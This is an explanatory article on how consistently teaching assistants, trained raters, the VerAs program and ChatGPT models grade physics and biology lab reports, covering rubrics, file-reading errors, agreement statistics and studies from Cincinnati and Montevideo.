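# How reliably AI grades student science lab reports, and what unreliable feedback does to learners

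## What a lab report contains and how a language model grades it

A lab report is a student's written account of an experiment. It usually includes the aim, theory, method, data, an estimate of the measurement uncertainty, and a conclusion. Science courses assign lab reports to teach students to reason from evidence, and teachers mark them with a rubric, which lists the criteria and the points for each. In large university courses, teaching assistants (graduate or senior students who teach the lab sections) do much of the marking. This takes them a long time, and two assistants do not always apply the same rubric the same way.

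Some teachers and researchers now use large language models for part of this work. These are the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, which take in text and images and produce text. The model receives the student's report and the rubric and returns a score with comments. A course can count the score as a grade or give students only the comments as formative feedback, meaning advice that helps them improve. Either use is fair only if the model's score and comments are right and stay the same when it grades the same report again.

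### Timing a pendulum

In a traditional introductory physics lab, students hang a weight on a string, pull it to one side, let go, and measure the period, the time one full swing takes. The textbook formula, which is derived by assuming a small release angle, is T = 2π√(L/g), where T is the period, L the length of the string and g the acceleration due to gravity. The formula does not include the release angle, so by this formula a swing from 20° takes as long as one from 10°. A careful student can measure that the swing from 20° takes longer.

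*Quantitative comparisons to promote inquiry in the introductory physics lab* (Holmes and Bonn, 2015) follows a pair of students timing a pendulum's swings. They first timed single swings, ten at each angle, and found 1.83 ± 0.08 seconds at 10° and 1.81 ± 0.08 seconds at 20°. The number after the ± is the uncertainty, an estimate of how far the measured value may plausibly lie from the true one. The students then timed ten swings together, and later twenty, and divided by the number of swings, which spread the error of starting and stopping the stopwatch over more swings. On the third attempt they found 1.830 ± 0.004 seconds at 10° and 1.851 ± 0.004 seconds at 20°.

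Whether 0.021 seconds is a real difference depends on the uncertainties. Holmes and Bonn have students divide the gap between two values, A and B, by their combined uncertainty to get a score, t′ = (A − B) / √(δA² + δB²), where δA and δB are the uncertainties in A and B. Ignoring the sign, the third attempt gives 0.021 / 0.0057, or about 3.7, and Holmes and Bonn treat anything above 3 as a likely difference. The first attempt gives 0.18, which is no evidence of a difference. The students concluded that the angle matters, and one of them wrote that he had expected the opposite.

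A report on this experiment would state the question, give the formula and its small-angle assumption, describe the twenty-swing method, tabulate the timings, work out the uncertainties and conclude that the period grows slightly with the angle. Requirements for pendulum labs vary between courses. *Lessons from pendulums* (Descamps, Tobin and colleagues, 2025) compares versions taught at three US universities. Cornell students work in a notebook that mixes instructions, code and their own notes, and they calculate the mean, the standard deviation (the typical spread of single timings) and the standard uncertainty. Tufts students write everything up within a session of two and a half hours. At the University of Washington Bothell, the rubric for the first two weeks includes a written teamwork agreement. A grader who applied that rubric at Tufts would mark students down for omitting an agreement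 they were never asked to write.

### Three checks

A human or machine grading such a report has to check at least three different things: whether a required part is missing, whether the conclusion follows from the data, and whether the student has handled the uncertainty properly.

Checking for a missing part is the easiest grading task, because the grader only has to look for it. *VerAs* (Atil, Sheikhi Karizaki and Passonneau, 2024) reproduces a rubric for pendulum reports that has seven criteria, each worth up to five points. For the first, a report earns all five points if its research question asks what affects the period of a pendulum and names mass, angle of release and string length as the variables. The grader can usually score this from one or two sentences near the start. Evidence for other criteria is harder to find, since students put things in unexpected places and a single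 sentence can be relevant to two criteria. Even human graders often disagree about which sentences answer which criterion.

To judge the conclusion, a grader has to compare it with data recorded much earlier in the report. Suppose a student writes on the last page that the release angle made no measurable difference. That conclusion is fair if the table on page three holds the pair's first set of timings, but it contradicts the data if the table holds the third set. A grader who reads only the conclusion cannot tell whether the data support it.

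The rubric can also make grades unfair. The one that Atil and colleagues reproduce treats the claim that the angle of release has no correlation with the period as correct, and deducts points from students who claim otherwise. That suits a class whose timings are too coarse to show the effect. But a model that followed this rubric exactly would penalise Holmes and Bonn's pair for reasoning correctly from data that support the opposite claim. Cornell avoids the problem by assessing students' process and explanation, whatever answer they reach.

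A grader has to do arithmetic to check an uncertainty. In *Dynamics of Productive Confirmation Framing in an Introductory Lab* (2024), three students timed five swings per measurement and put their timing uncertainty at ±0.2 seconds. Dividing by five gives an uncertainty of ±0.04 seconds for one period. If they had forgotten to divide and had written ±0.2 seconds beside each period, the report would still contain an uncertainty with units and perhaps an explanation, and a grader would catch the mistake only by doing the division.

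Holmes and Bonn describe faults that are harder to see. Many of their students had previously used a percent error, the difference between their result and the accepted value as a share of the accepted value. A section such as "error analysis" should estimate measurement uncertainty and explain its sources, but a student can fill it with a percent error and not estimate any uncertainty. Some students also widen their uncertainties after the fact so that the result agrees with theory. To catch that, a grader has to recompute the uncertainty from the raw timings, if the report includes them.

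A rubric can award full marks for discussing errors without requiring any numbers. The pendulum rubric from *VerAs* gives one point for discussing a random error (one that scatters repeated measurements in both directions) and one for a way to reduce it. It gives two more for a systematic error (one that shifts every measurement the same way) and its remedy, and a fifth for any further error. A tool that grades this criterion well may only have confirmed that the report contains certain statements, so anyone judging the tool has to read the rubric first.

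### From the file to the comments

The file type a student uploads can determine whether the model receives the report's graphs. According to *File inputs*, a developer guide from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, the model receives a PDF as both text and page images, but a Word document as text only, without its charts and pictures. The model may then comment that the student forgot to include a graph. OpenAI recommends converting the document to PDF first. Spreadsheets can also lose data because the software reads at most the first 1,000 rows of each sheet, so a long sensor log may be cut off.

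Next, software converts the file into a form the model can process. Anthropic's *PDF support*, the equivalent guide for Claude, describes much the same arrangement, in which the system converts each page into an image and supplies the page's text with it. Researchers also set up their own process. In *Exploring the potential of ChatGPT for feedback and evaluation in experimental physics*, Abreu, Suárez and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 grade physics lab reports. They used one program to extract the digital text and another for optical character recognition, which turns pictures of characters into text, and gave the model only the extracted text.

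A reading error happens at this stage, before any judgement, when the software, or the model looking at a page image, gets an equation, table or graph wrong. If the root sign drops out of the pendulum formula, T = 2π√(L/g) becomes T = 2πL/g, and the model will mark correct physics as wrong. Abreu and colleagues found errors of this kind in real student reports. Page images keep the root sign, but models can misread them in other ways. OpenAI warns that its models may misread small text and may struggle with graphs whose lines differ in colour or in solid and dashed strokes, a common way to draw theory and measurement on one plot. Anthropic warns that Claude may make mistakes or invent content when images are low-quality, rotated or very small. Resolution also depends on a setting. At low detail, OpenAI's software shrinks an image to fit within 512 by 512 pixels before GPT-6 Astra receives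 it, which leaves about ten pixels a line for a page of fifty lines. A teacher who buys a finished grading product may never learn which setting it uses.

The model also needs a prompt, the written instructions that go with the report. *Using Large Language Models to Assign Partial Credit to Students' Explanations* (2024) gives an example, though for short explanations of physics problems rather than lab reports. The prompt tells the model to act as a college physics teacher, gives the problem, the rubric, the student's explanation and rules for grading, and requires the output to end in a row of ones and zeros. Each student's answer goes in a separate request, so the model grades it without any memory of the others. Its standard therefore can't slip between the first script and the fortieth, as a human grader's can. But the model also can't detect when half the class loses the same point,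 a pattern from which a teacher would conclude that the apparatus or the instructions were at fault.

Abreu and colleagues asked for more detail in each grading: a score for every criterion, a justification, a note of strengths and weaknesses, and a short overall evaluation. Their instructions included a checklist that covered equations, graphs, significant figures, uncertainties and the fit between data and conclusions. If a criterion is vague, the model may interpret it differently from the teacher. For example, "discusses uncertainty" doesn't specify whether writing ±0.2 without explanation counts.

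The model then writes its scores and comments one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Even when the timings are in its input, it can make arithmetic errors, overlook the table, or write a fluent comment that would fit any pendulum report.

A language model can also give the same report two different marks. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one by a weighted random draw. The marks that change between runs are therefore mostly borderline ones. Suppose that for the uncertainty criterion "4" has a probability of 0.55 and "3" has a probability of 0.45. Two runs will disagree about half the time (2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.495). If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, they will disagree about one time in fifty.

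A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so every run should be identical, but in practice runs can differ. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the cause to rounding. A computer that keeps only three digits, for example, adds 1,230 and 23.4 and gets 1,250. Since every addition rounds, the order of the additions can change the total. A provider's server handles requests from many users in groups, and the size of the group, which depends on how busy the server is, can change that order. A teacher who submits the same report once when the server is quiet and again when it is busy may therefore get slightly different probabilities.

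Small rounding differences usually don't change what a model writes. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found the variation negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. But one changed token can alter everything the model writes after it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in models that reason at length before answering, small rounding differences early on can grow into a different chain of reasoning.

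Finally, the scores and comments go to the teacher, the student or both. In human review, a teacher checks the grade or comment before it takes effect. This can stop an error only if the teacher goes back to the student's report, because a confident comment on a garbled equation looks just like a confident comment on a real one. If the comments go straight to the student, someone who is still learning the material has to spot the error.

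### Counting the mistakes

A false flag is a fault that the tool reports but that is not in the student's work, such as the "missing" graph from the Word file. A miss is a real fault that the tool does not report, such as the undivided ±0.2. The student can dispute a false flag because it appears as a comment, but a miss stays hidden unless somebody grades the report again.

Reliability is how consistently the same work gets the same mark when it is graded again, by the same grader or a different one. Validity is how well the mark reflects the quality it is meant to measure. For example, a tool that gave one point for every hundred words would be perfectly reliable but hardly valid.

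Researchers usually measure agreement by comparing the tool's marks with a teacher's. In an invented example, a teacher gives five reports 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, and the tool marks each one two points lower.

Rank correlation, usually Spearman's rho, measures how similarly two graders order the same reports, on a scale from −1 to 1. With no ties, the formula is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of reports and d is the difference between a report's two ranks. Teacher and tool put the five reports in the same order, so every d is 0 and ρ is 1, even though each of the tool's marks is 2 points too low. Mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between the two marks, does reflect this difference and is 2 here. But it ignores direction, so it would also be 2 for a tool that marked some reports 2 points too high and others 2 points too low. Adding the same number of points to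 every mark would not correct that tool's errors.

Chance-corrected agreement adjusts for the matches expected by chance. Cohen's kappa is (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the share of reports on which the graders match exactly and p_e is the share expected if each assigned the same marks at random. Here p_o is 0. The graders have three marks in common, 6, 7 and 8, and each grader gives each of these to one report in five. So p_e is 3 × 1/25 = 0.12 and kappa is −0.14, slightly worse than chance. Krippendorff's alpha can take the size of the gaps into account. For numerical marks, it is 1 − D_o / D_e, where D_o is the average squared gap between the two marks on a report and D_e is the average squared gap between any two of the ten marks. Here D_o is 4 and D_e is 6.67, so alpha is 0.40.

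Now suppose that a second tool gives every report an 8.

| Measure | Tool gives 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | Tool gives 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 1.00 | undefined |
| Mean absolute error | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.14 | 0.00 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The second tool has the smaller mean absolute error but does not distinguish good reports from poor ones, while the first can be corrected by adding 2 points to each mark. Mean absolute error is most misleading when most reports in a class earn similar marks, because a tool can then come close to all of the marks without distinguishing between the reports.

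All four measures treat the teacher's marks as the standard, but teachers also disagree with one another, so a tool can fall short of perfect agreement with one teacher and still match that teacher's marks as closely as a second teacher would. Atil and colleagues note that a total can be right even when the score on every criterion is wrong. If the teacher gives 5 for theory and 1 for uncertainty and the tool gives 1 and 5, the student gets the correct total but rewrites the theory section instead of the uncertainty section.

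## Physics lab reports in Cincinnati graded by assistants, trained raters and a program

Judging how well an AI tool grades lab reports requires knowing how well people grade them. Some of the most detailed figures come from an introductory physics course at the University of Cincinnati. In *The Ideal versus the Real Deal in Assessment of Physics Lab Report*, Passonneau, Koenig and colleagues (2023) had four trained raters regrade 1,079 reports on the pendulum and 1,005 on Newton's second law, which relates an object's acceleration to the force on it. They compared the new marks with the teaching assistants' original marks.

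Students in the course ran their experiments in groups of three or four, starting from an open question such as what affects the period of a pendulum. Each student wrote up the results at home. Most of the reports date from autumn 2018 and spring 2019. Slightly more than half came from engineering majors, and the rest from students in the health and life sciences.

### Training the raters

The assistants had marked each criterion on a three-point scale. Passonneau and colleagues replaced this with a scale from 0 to 5 and spelled out what a report needed for each point. Their raters were advanced undergraduates in computer science who had taken one to three years of physics courses. In training, the raters marked the same few reports separately, then met with the researchers to discuss where their marks differed and reword the rubric. After the first three pendulum reports, the group decided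 that a student describing an experiment should also discuss what the graphs and error bars show. Later they split the criteria on the theoretical equation and on experimental errors into five elements each, so that raters could count the elements present.

Training ended once the raters' average correlation reached 0.60, the rubric needed no further changes, and no rater had serious questions about how to interpret it. On average, each rater spent 5.67 hours marking and about four hours in meetings.

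The raters then graded the reports in batches. Most reports went to a single rater, but each batch included some that all four graded, without knowing which ones were shared. In total, they shared 65 reports on the pendulum and 81 on Newton's law. The average correlation between raters on the shared pendulum reports was 0.62 in the first batch and between 0.72 and 0.77 in the next four. For Newton's law, it started at 0.57 and then stayed between 0.72 and 0.78, except in the third batch, when one rater was unavailable and it dropped to 0.50.

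These figures are Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. Passonneau and colleagues calculated them across the seven or eight criteria in each report, then averaged the results. A high value therefore means that two raters gave their higher and lower scores to the same criteria within a report, even if one of them marked every criterion a point lower.

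Some of the agreement also comes from some criteria being easier than others. In the pendulum reports, 68% of the ratings for stating the research question were a 5, and in the Newton reports, 68% of the ratings for one difficult equation were a 0. Two raters who knew only which criteria students usually find hard would agree to some extent without reading the report. Krippendorff's alpha, which takes into account how far apart the ratings are, averaged about 0.6 for both assignments.

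Researchers who regrade biology reports get figures in a similar range. In *A course-based undergraduate research experience examining neurodegeneration in Drosophila melanogaster*, two graders practised on two rounds of six reports, then marked 38 reports. Their overall scores had a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, of 0.71. In *An introductory biology research-rich laboratory course shows improvements in students’ research skills*, scores from pairs of coders who marked lab reports, exam answers and other written work correlated at 0.72 to 0.89. The graders and coders still disagreed regularly, even though they had a shared rubric, practice and time, which most teaching assistants lack.

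### The assistants' marks

Passonneau and colleagues converted both sets of marks to percentages and compared them for the sections that the raters had scored.

| | Pendulum | Newton's second law |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants' mean mark | 89% | 92% |
| Raters' mean mark | 59% | 43% |
| Correlation between assistants and raters | 0.32 | 0.19 |

Across reports, students whom the assistants marked highly also tended to do slightly better with the raters. Judging by the squared correlations, one set of marks accounts for about 10% of the variation in the other for the pendulum and under 4% for Newton's law. Passonneau and colleagues write that the two sets do not correlate. With a thousand reports, the Newton's law correlation of 0.19 is distinguishable from zero, but a student could hardly use one mark to predict the other.

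The two sets of marks would also lead an instructor to opposite conclusions about the class. On the second report, which was harder, the assistants' marks rose slightly while the raters' mean dropped by 16 points. An instructor with only the assistants' marks would not have learned that most students could not give an equation for a system with several forces acting on it, or that they were weak on the limits of their results. That last criterion averaged 1.94 out of 5 in the pendulum reports and 2.30 in the Newton reports.

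It is harder to say how much of this is the assistants' fault. The gap between the mean scores is the least informative part, because the two scales measure different things. Under the raters' rubric, a pendulum report that discusses one random error and a way to reduce it earns two points out of five, or 40%. An assistant with three levels to choose from could reasonably have given the same passage full marks. The researchers also added the finer requirements after the students had written their reports for the original rubric, so some students lost points for leaving out things nobody had clearly asked for.

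This objection applies less to the correlations, since a uniformly harsher scale would not change them. But the assistants' marks were close to the top of the scale, with standard deviations of only 11 and 9 points. When nearly everyone gets about 90%, small and partly accidental differences decide the order, and the correlation with any other grader will be low. Even then, the assistants' marks would be a poor guide to who had written the better report.

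The raters' marks are also an imperfect standard. Passonneau and colleagues were interested in students' scientific writing, so the raters scored only the discussion and conclusion. The study therefore didn't measure how well people check a student's uncertainty calculation, and only partly measured how well they judge whether the conclusion follows from the data. In one pair of published excerpts, the higher-scoring student refers to the graph of mass against period and its error bars, while the lower-scoring student makes a correct claim without mentioning the error bars. The rubric gives points for using the evidence, but a rater could award them without checking that the graph was right.

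The raters were four computer science students, not physics instructors. They learned to apply one rubric the same way over several weeks of discussion, which is good evidence of reliability but weaker evidence of validity. A physicist might give credit for an unusual but sound argument that the rubric does not anticipate. The study compared assistants' marks with raters' marks, so it cannot show whether two assistants would have agreed with each other. The assistants may have been inconsistent or may have consistently valued something different from the raters.

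Passonneau and colleagues suggest that the finer rubric, a training session and some marked examples could make assistants more reliable, and that faster grading might make up for the time spent on training. The raters took about six and a half minutes per report, against an estimated ten for the assistants. But the raters graded only two sections while the assistants graded whole reports, so the time saved may be smaller than it looks, or there may be none.

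### Engineering majors and life science majors

The assistants gave engineering majors slightly higher marks than life science majors on the pendulum report and marked the two groups about equally on the Newton's law report. The trained raters found no significant difference on the pendulum report, but on Newton's law they gave the life science students a higher mean score, 46% against 41%. Passonneau and colleagues conclude that the assistants were biased in favour of the engineering students.

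The raters' results make that plausible, since compared with the raters' marks, the assistants' marks tilted towards engineers in both assignments. The life science students were in their third or fourth year and had often written lab reports in biology and chemistry, so they may well have written better discussions.

The timing of the reports suggests another explanation. About two thirds of the life science reports came from autumn 2018, a term with no engineering reports in the sample. Most of the engineering reports came from spring 2019. If the assistants who taught in spring graded more generously, engineering students would get higher marks even if no assistant favoured them. Spring 2019 had students from both groups, so a comparison within that term would help to separate the two explanations, but Passonneau and colleagues do not report one. Either way, some students got higher marks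 than others for work that the raters judged no better.

### What assistants comment on

Assistants may also pay attention to different things than the raters did. The clearest evidence comes from a biology course at a private university in New England. *Teaching Assistant Attention and Responsiveness to Student Reasoning in Written Work* examined how five assistants marked 20 reports on an experiment in which students fed caterpillars different diets and measured their growth. The researchers could classify 421 of the assistants' marks and comments. Of these, 321 concerned style and form, 54 the student's reasoning and 46 factual correctness. Every assistant commented mostly on style and form, with shares from 62% to 87%.

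Style and form included grammar, verb tense, clarity and the organisation of sections. A comment counted as about reasoning if it addressed the student's idea, such as a margin question about how the student planned to carry out a proposed experiment.

Interviews suggest that the assistants could follow students' reasoning when something prompted them to. One student, whom the researchers call Micky, predicted that caterpillars might grow larger on a diet with nicotine because nicotine contains nitrogen. Her assistant, Abby, at first dismissed the remarks about nitrogen as irrelevant to the experiment. When the interviewer happened to ask what Micky was trying to say in a different sentence, Abby began to work out the argument, and when she reached the nitrogen passage again she saw why it was there. She still disagreed, but now on the grounds that an animal can tolerate a chemical without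 doing better on it.

The course had given Abby and her colleagues little reason to read this way. Their assessment training stressed the assignment's learning goals, and grading in these labs dealt mainly with style, form and correct information. They received a rubric without instructions for using it. The study covered five assistants in one course, who chose which of their reports the researchers analysed, so the exact percentages may not apply to physics or to Cincinnati. The study examined comments and did not check whether the grades were right.

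Still, it matters for anyone who uses assistants' work to judge an AI tool, because a tool could match comments like these almost perfectly while giving students very little feedback on whether their conclusions follow from their data.

Some courses have tried to make grading more consistent by changing how assistants work together. *Consistency Matters* (Schmitz, TerBush and colleagues, 2026) describes an introductory physics lab at the University of Illinois where only the coordinator may change the rubric. Assistants may deduct points only under that rubric and must attach an explanation where the error occurs in the report. A report that falls between two levels normally gets the higher one, and the assistants discuss doubtful cases in a group chat. In a first-year engineering design course at the same university, mentors who know each team's project write the comments, and one head assistant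 then assigns all the grades. Schmitz and colleagues say that these arrangements made grading more consistent, but they give no before-and-after measurements.

According to an abstract in the US National Science Foundation's public repository, instructors in a senior chemical engineering lab scored four reports on a fifteen-part rubric. Their agreement was excellent on the overall score but only fair or poor on some parts. Agreement improved after they discussed their reasons and merged some of the parts where it had been weak.

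### VerAs

Atil and colleagues used the raters' marks to train a program called VerAs, short for "verify then assess". Its design predates the practice of grading by prompting a chatbot. It is built from small language models that convert text into lists of numbers and do not write replies. VerAs scores each criterion from 0 to 5 and gives no comments.

The first part, the verifier, decides whether a report addresses a criterion. It turns the criterion and every sentence of the report into lists of numbers and calculates how similar each sentence is to the criterion. It then averages the three highest similarities and converts this average, D, into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−10(D − 0.5))). An average similarity of 0.7 gives a probability of 0.88 that the report addresses the criterion, and 0.3 gives 0.12. Nobody had labelled the relevant sentences in the training reports,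 so the verifier learned only from whether the rater had given each report more than zero on each criterion.

The second part, the grader, receives the three sentences, the criterion and the full report, and calculates a probability for each of the six possible scores. Atil and colleagues trained it with a penalty for putting probability on wrong scores, which grows with their distance from the rater's score. In the simplest version, if the right score is 4 and the grader puts a probability of 0.5 on a 5, the penalty is 0.69 (the negative logarithm of 1 − 0.5). If it puts the same probability on a 0, the penalty is four times as large. Training with an ordinary penalty that treats all wrong scores alike produced a worse grader.

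Atil and colleagues trained VerAs on 1,666 reports, used 209 more to adjust its settings and tested it on the remaining 208. Its agreement with the raters on total scores, measured by alpha, was 0.77. An essay-scoring program that ignored the rubric reached 0.68, a question-answering system adapted to the task reached 0.67, and a version of VerAs with a separate scorer for each criterion reached 0.70. The mean squared error of VerAs was 19.11, or a typical error of about 4.4 points. The pendulum reports were scored out of 35 points and the Newton's law reports out of 40.

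When the researchers gave the grader three random sentences instead of the ones the verifier chose, alpha on the totals fell to 0.69, but the mean squared error barely changed, at 19.24. So the program could estimate a total about as closely without finding the right passages, presumably because it still received the whole report. The choice of sentences mattered much more for scores on single criteria, where random sentences cut the average alpha from 0.46 to 0.27 on the pendulum reports and from 0.54 to 0.35 on the Newton reports.

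VerAs did worse than the human raters on those criterion scores, which are what a student would use to revise a report. Its alphas were 0.46 and 0.54, compared with about 0.6 among the raters, although the two sets of figures come from different reports. Passonneau and colleagues did not publish the raters' agreement on total scores, so the program's 0.77 on totals does not show that it outperformed them.

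VerAs was also weak at checking whether a required part was missing, which ought to be the easiest check. Its verifier was right 92% of the time on the pendulum reports and 81% of the time on the Newton reports. A program that always gave the most common answer for each criterion would have scored the same. The verifier did worst on the second equation in the Newton report, which students found hardest. In the test set, the rater had given roughly 47 students at least one point for that equation, but the verifier recognised it for only about six of them and treated it as absent for the other 41 or so.

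To find out how hard it is to pick the relevant sentences, the first author and a colleague did so for 20 reports. They knew each report's score on each criterion and could choose any number of sentences. Their agreement, measured with a form of Krippendorff's alpha for comparing sets, was 0.54 on the pendulum reports and 0.43 on the Newton reports. They chose between 1.3 and 8.4 sentences on average, depending on the person and the criterion. Atil and colleagues attribute this partly to long sentences in which only one clause is relevant.

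If an AI tool highlights a different sentence as evidence from the one a teacher would have picked, that is a weak sign of a mistake, because a second teacher might well have picked another one too. It makes more sense for the teacher to check whether the highlighted passage supports the score.

VerAs needs retraining for each new set of assignments, and it was trained on more than 1,600 marked reports for these two. Few teachers introducing a new experiment have nearly that many. A modern language model needs only the rubric and the report, which is the main reason current tools work differently. Passonneau's group has since used such models in *Concept-based Rubrics Improve LLM Formative Assessment and Data Synthesis* (Wei, Beckman and colleagues, 2025), but to assess answers to open-ended science and mathematics questions, which are much shorter than lab reports.

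Nobody appears to have published a test of a current language model on the Cincinnati reports, although the dataset came out in 2022. Recent tests use other reports. In *A RAG-Enhanced Human-in-the-Loop Framework* (Abbi, Skouri and Raoufi, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o graded 56 electrical engineering reports, and its grades had a correlation of 0.988 with the instructors'. That is higher than the correlation between the biology researchers' grades. However, the model had reference solutions to compare the reports with, and it received only their text, without the circuit diagrams and plots.

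A new test on the Cincinnati reports would also be less relevant to the course today than it would have been in 2019. According to Koenig, Bao and colleagues, in *Introductory Physics Scientific Reasoning Labs with In-Class Collaborative Lab Report Writing*, students now write their reports together in class because instructors worried that students were relying on ChatGPT and on reports from earlier years.

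## GPT-5.4 grading physics lab reports in Montevideo

Researchers in Uruguay have twice had ChatGPT models grade real lab reports from Experimental Physics I, a course for second-year engineering students at the Universidad de la República in Montevideo. They gave examples of the model's mistakes in the first trial, then counted the mistakes and compared the model's marks with the instructors' in the second.

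### Pendulum reports and ChatGPT 5.0

Abreu and colleagues published the first trial in October 2025. They gave ChatGPT 5.0 about 50 reports from the 2024 course and the instructors' evaluation guide for two experiments, one on the simple pendulum and one on errors and uncertainties. In one setup, a script sent the reports to the model in a batch through OpenAI's programming interface. In the other, the researchers used a customised ChatGPT called "Physics Instructor GPT" in the normal chat window, where they could ask follow-up questions.

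Both setups gave dependable comments on form. The model consistently checked the title, the objectives and the general organisation, including details such as whether an objective started with an infinitive verb ("to determine g").

The comments on physics were much less dependable, especially from the batch script. The model flagged errors that did not exist and called correctly written formulas wrong. In one comment, it objected that a report gave the pendulum's angular frequency as ω = g/l, without the square root. Students do forget square roots, so a teacher who saw only this comment could not tell whether the student had left it out or the model had misread the report. The model also reported missing raw data, figures or histograms that students had included. When the researchers uploaded a histogram as an image in the chat window, the model described it accurately, including its mean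 period of 1.96 seconds and standard deviation of 0.02 seconds.

Abreu and colleagues write that many of the technical corrections were unreliable, but they do not count them or measure agreement with the instructors' marks. The trial is therefore evidence that these mistakes happen, but it does not establish how often.

### 57 reports on reaction time

The second trial, which Abreu and colleagues published in 2026, used GPT-5.4 and reports from the 2025 course. In the lab experiment, one student holds a 50 cm ruler upright and drops it without warning, and a partner catches it as quickly as possible. The distance the ruler falls, y, gives the reaction time through the free-fall formula t = √(2y/g), so a fall of 20 cm means a reaction time of 0.202 seconds.

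Because reaction times vary, students repeat the drop many times, plot the distances in a histogram, fit a bell curve to it and calculate the uncertainty of the mean, which is s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of the distances and N is the number of drops. Suppose a pair of students makes 100 drops and finds a mean of 20 cm and a standard deviation of 4 cm. Their uncertainty is 4/√100, or 0.4 cm, which makes the reaction time uncertain by about 0.002 seconds.

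Abreu and colleagues chose this experiment because its detailed instructions lead to reports that are similar in structure but differ in reasoning. The similar structure probably makes these reports easier to grade than reports on experiments that students design themselves.

Students wrote the reports in pairs and submitted them as PDFs. Abreu and colleagues picked 57 of the 150 submissions at random, removed the names and had GPT-5.4 grade them with the same 10-point rubric that the instructors had used. The model received only the text that two programs had extracted from each PDF. They had also tried sending whole PDFs to a model that can read images, but it read small figures, embedded equations and low-resolution scans inconsistently, so they used extracted text for the main test.

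Extraction lets anyone open the text file and see exactly what the model received. It is also more stable, but that does not help if the software drops a symbol, because it will drop the same one every time.

### The marks

GPT-5.4 gave the reports an average of 7.91 points out of 10, and the instructors gave them 8.63. The mean absolute error was 1.01 points. Together, these figures show that the model usually graded more harshly than the instructors. About 0.87 points of the error came from reports it marked lower than they did, and only about 0.14 from reports it marked higher.

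Adding 0.72 points to every mark would make the two averages equal, but the model's ranking of the reports is the bigger problem. The rank correlation was only 0.38, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 0.12 to 0.59 given the 57 reports. The model's marks tended to rise with the instructors', but a teacher who used them to find the weakest reports would probably pick a rather different set than the instructors would.

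### 48 comments per report

Abreu and colleagues also examined the comments accompanying the marks. Two of them, both experienced physics teachers, classified each comment separately and then settled their disagreements. They counted a comment as correct if it identified the feature the rubric covered and backed the score with evidence from the report. A superficial comment was plausible but did not address the specific requirement, such as "sufficient description" for the experimental setup. A comment was invalid if the report did not support it, either because it contradicted the evidence or because the model could not access the evidence.

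They then sorted the invalid comments by how the reading problem showed. In an admitted reading error, the model wrote that it could not read something. In a hidden reading error, it judged damaged or incomplete text as if nothing were wrong. (Abreu and colleagues call these explicit and inferred limitations.)

| Section of the report | Correct | Superficial | Invalid | Admitted reading error | Hidden reading error | Number of comments |
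|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | 87% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 255 |
| Theoretical background | 89% | 8% | 6% | 3% | 3% | 335 |
| Experimental setup | 84% | 10% | 6% | 3% | 4% | 360 |
| Data analysis | 84% | 5% | 10% | 4% | 6% | 820 |
| Conclusions | 85% | 5% | 11% | 2% | 9% | 252 |
| Overall assessment | 81% | 12% | 7% | 4% | 3% | 739 |

The shares of correct, superficial and invalid comments on theoretical background add up to 103%. Rounding cannot explain that, so at least one figure is wrong. The error affects about ten comments and makes little difference to the totals.

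The reports received 2,761 comments in all, or about 48 each. A typical pair of students would get about 41 correct comments, four superficial ones and three or four invalid ones. One or two of the invalid comments would be notes that the model could not read something, and about two would contain a reading error that the model did not flag.

An admitted error, such as "the image of the setup cannot be clearly distinguished," does not falsely flag a mistake by the student, but the student can still lose marks if the model withholds points for what it could not check. The hidden errors are more dangerous because they look like ordinary comments.

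Many of the 48 comments only confirm that something is present and correct, so two hidden errors in 48 may understate how often criticisms are wrong. Abreu and colleagues do not separate praise from criticism, but if a report received 12 criticisms and both hidden errors were among them, one in six criticisms would be wrong. That rate would matter more to students than the rate across all comments, because they mostly act on criticisms.

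The averages probably also hide large differences between reports. Software can usually extract a typed equation more easily than one pasted in as a picture, so one pair might get no invalid comments and another might get ten, for reasons unrelated to physics.

The model's comments were worst where it needed evidence from several parts of the report. None of its comments on the objectives were invalid, because it could judge them from a few lines of ordinary text. Conclusions had the highest share of invalid comments, most of which were hidden errors. To judge a conclusion, the model needed the results, which were often in a graph lost during extraction.

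The researchers did not regrade the reports, so the table gives no count of misses.

### How a lost square root became a wrong criticism

One of the hidden errors involved the formula for the uncertainty of the mean. A pair of students had written s/√N, but GPT-5.4 did not recognise the square root and read the formula as s/N, a mistake that students do make. It commented that the students had confused the correct estimate with s/N. The researchers checked the comment against the original PDF, found the root and classified the comment as invalid.

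The model's statistical reasoning was sound here, and its criticism would have been right if the students had written s/N. A teacher who did not open the PDF would have had no reason to doubt the criticism, and students who trusted it might have replaced a correct formula with a wrong one.

The rest of the report could have exposed the error. In the example of 100 drops, students who used s/N would have reported an uncertainty of 0.04 cm, while students who used s/√N would have reported 0.4 cm. A grader would have to redo the calculation to notice that 0.4 cm doesn't match s/N, which would be a reason to suspect the formula had been misread.

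The model also had trouble with the factor ½ in the free-fall formula when students wrote it inline, without a horizontal bar. If the model misses that factor, a 20 cm fall appears to take 0.143 seconds instead of 0.202, and the model may treat a correct reaction time as a mistake.

GPT-5.4 could flag unreadable text only when the damage was visible. When symbols were garbled, it sometimes wrote that it could not check a formula. But s/N is a legible formula, and nothing in the extracted text shows that a root sign is missing. Better instructions might have led the model to flag more of the visible damage, but they could not have helped it detect a missing symbol that left no trace in the text.

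### Asking the model to look again

The researchers then used a chat with the model to revisit some of the reports that had received invalid comments, asking about one rubric item at a time and pointing to the specific equation or figure. In the cases they reviewed, the model took the evidence into account and its new comments no longer had the same reading problem.

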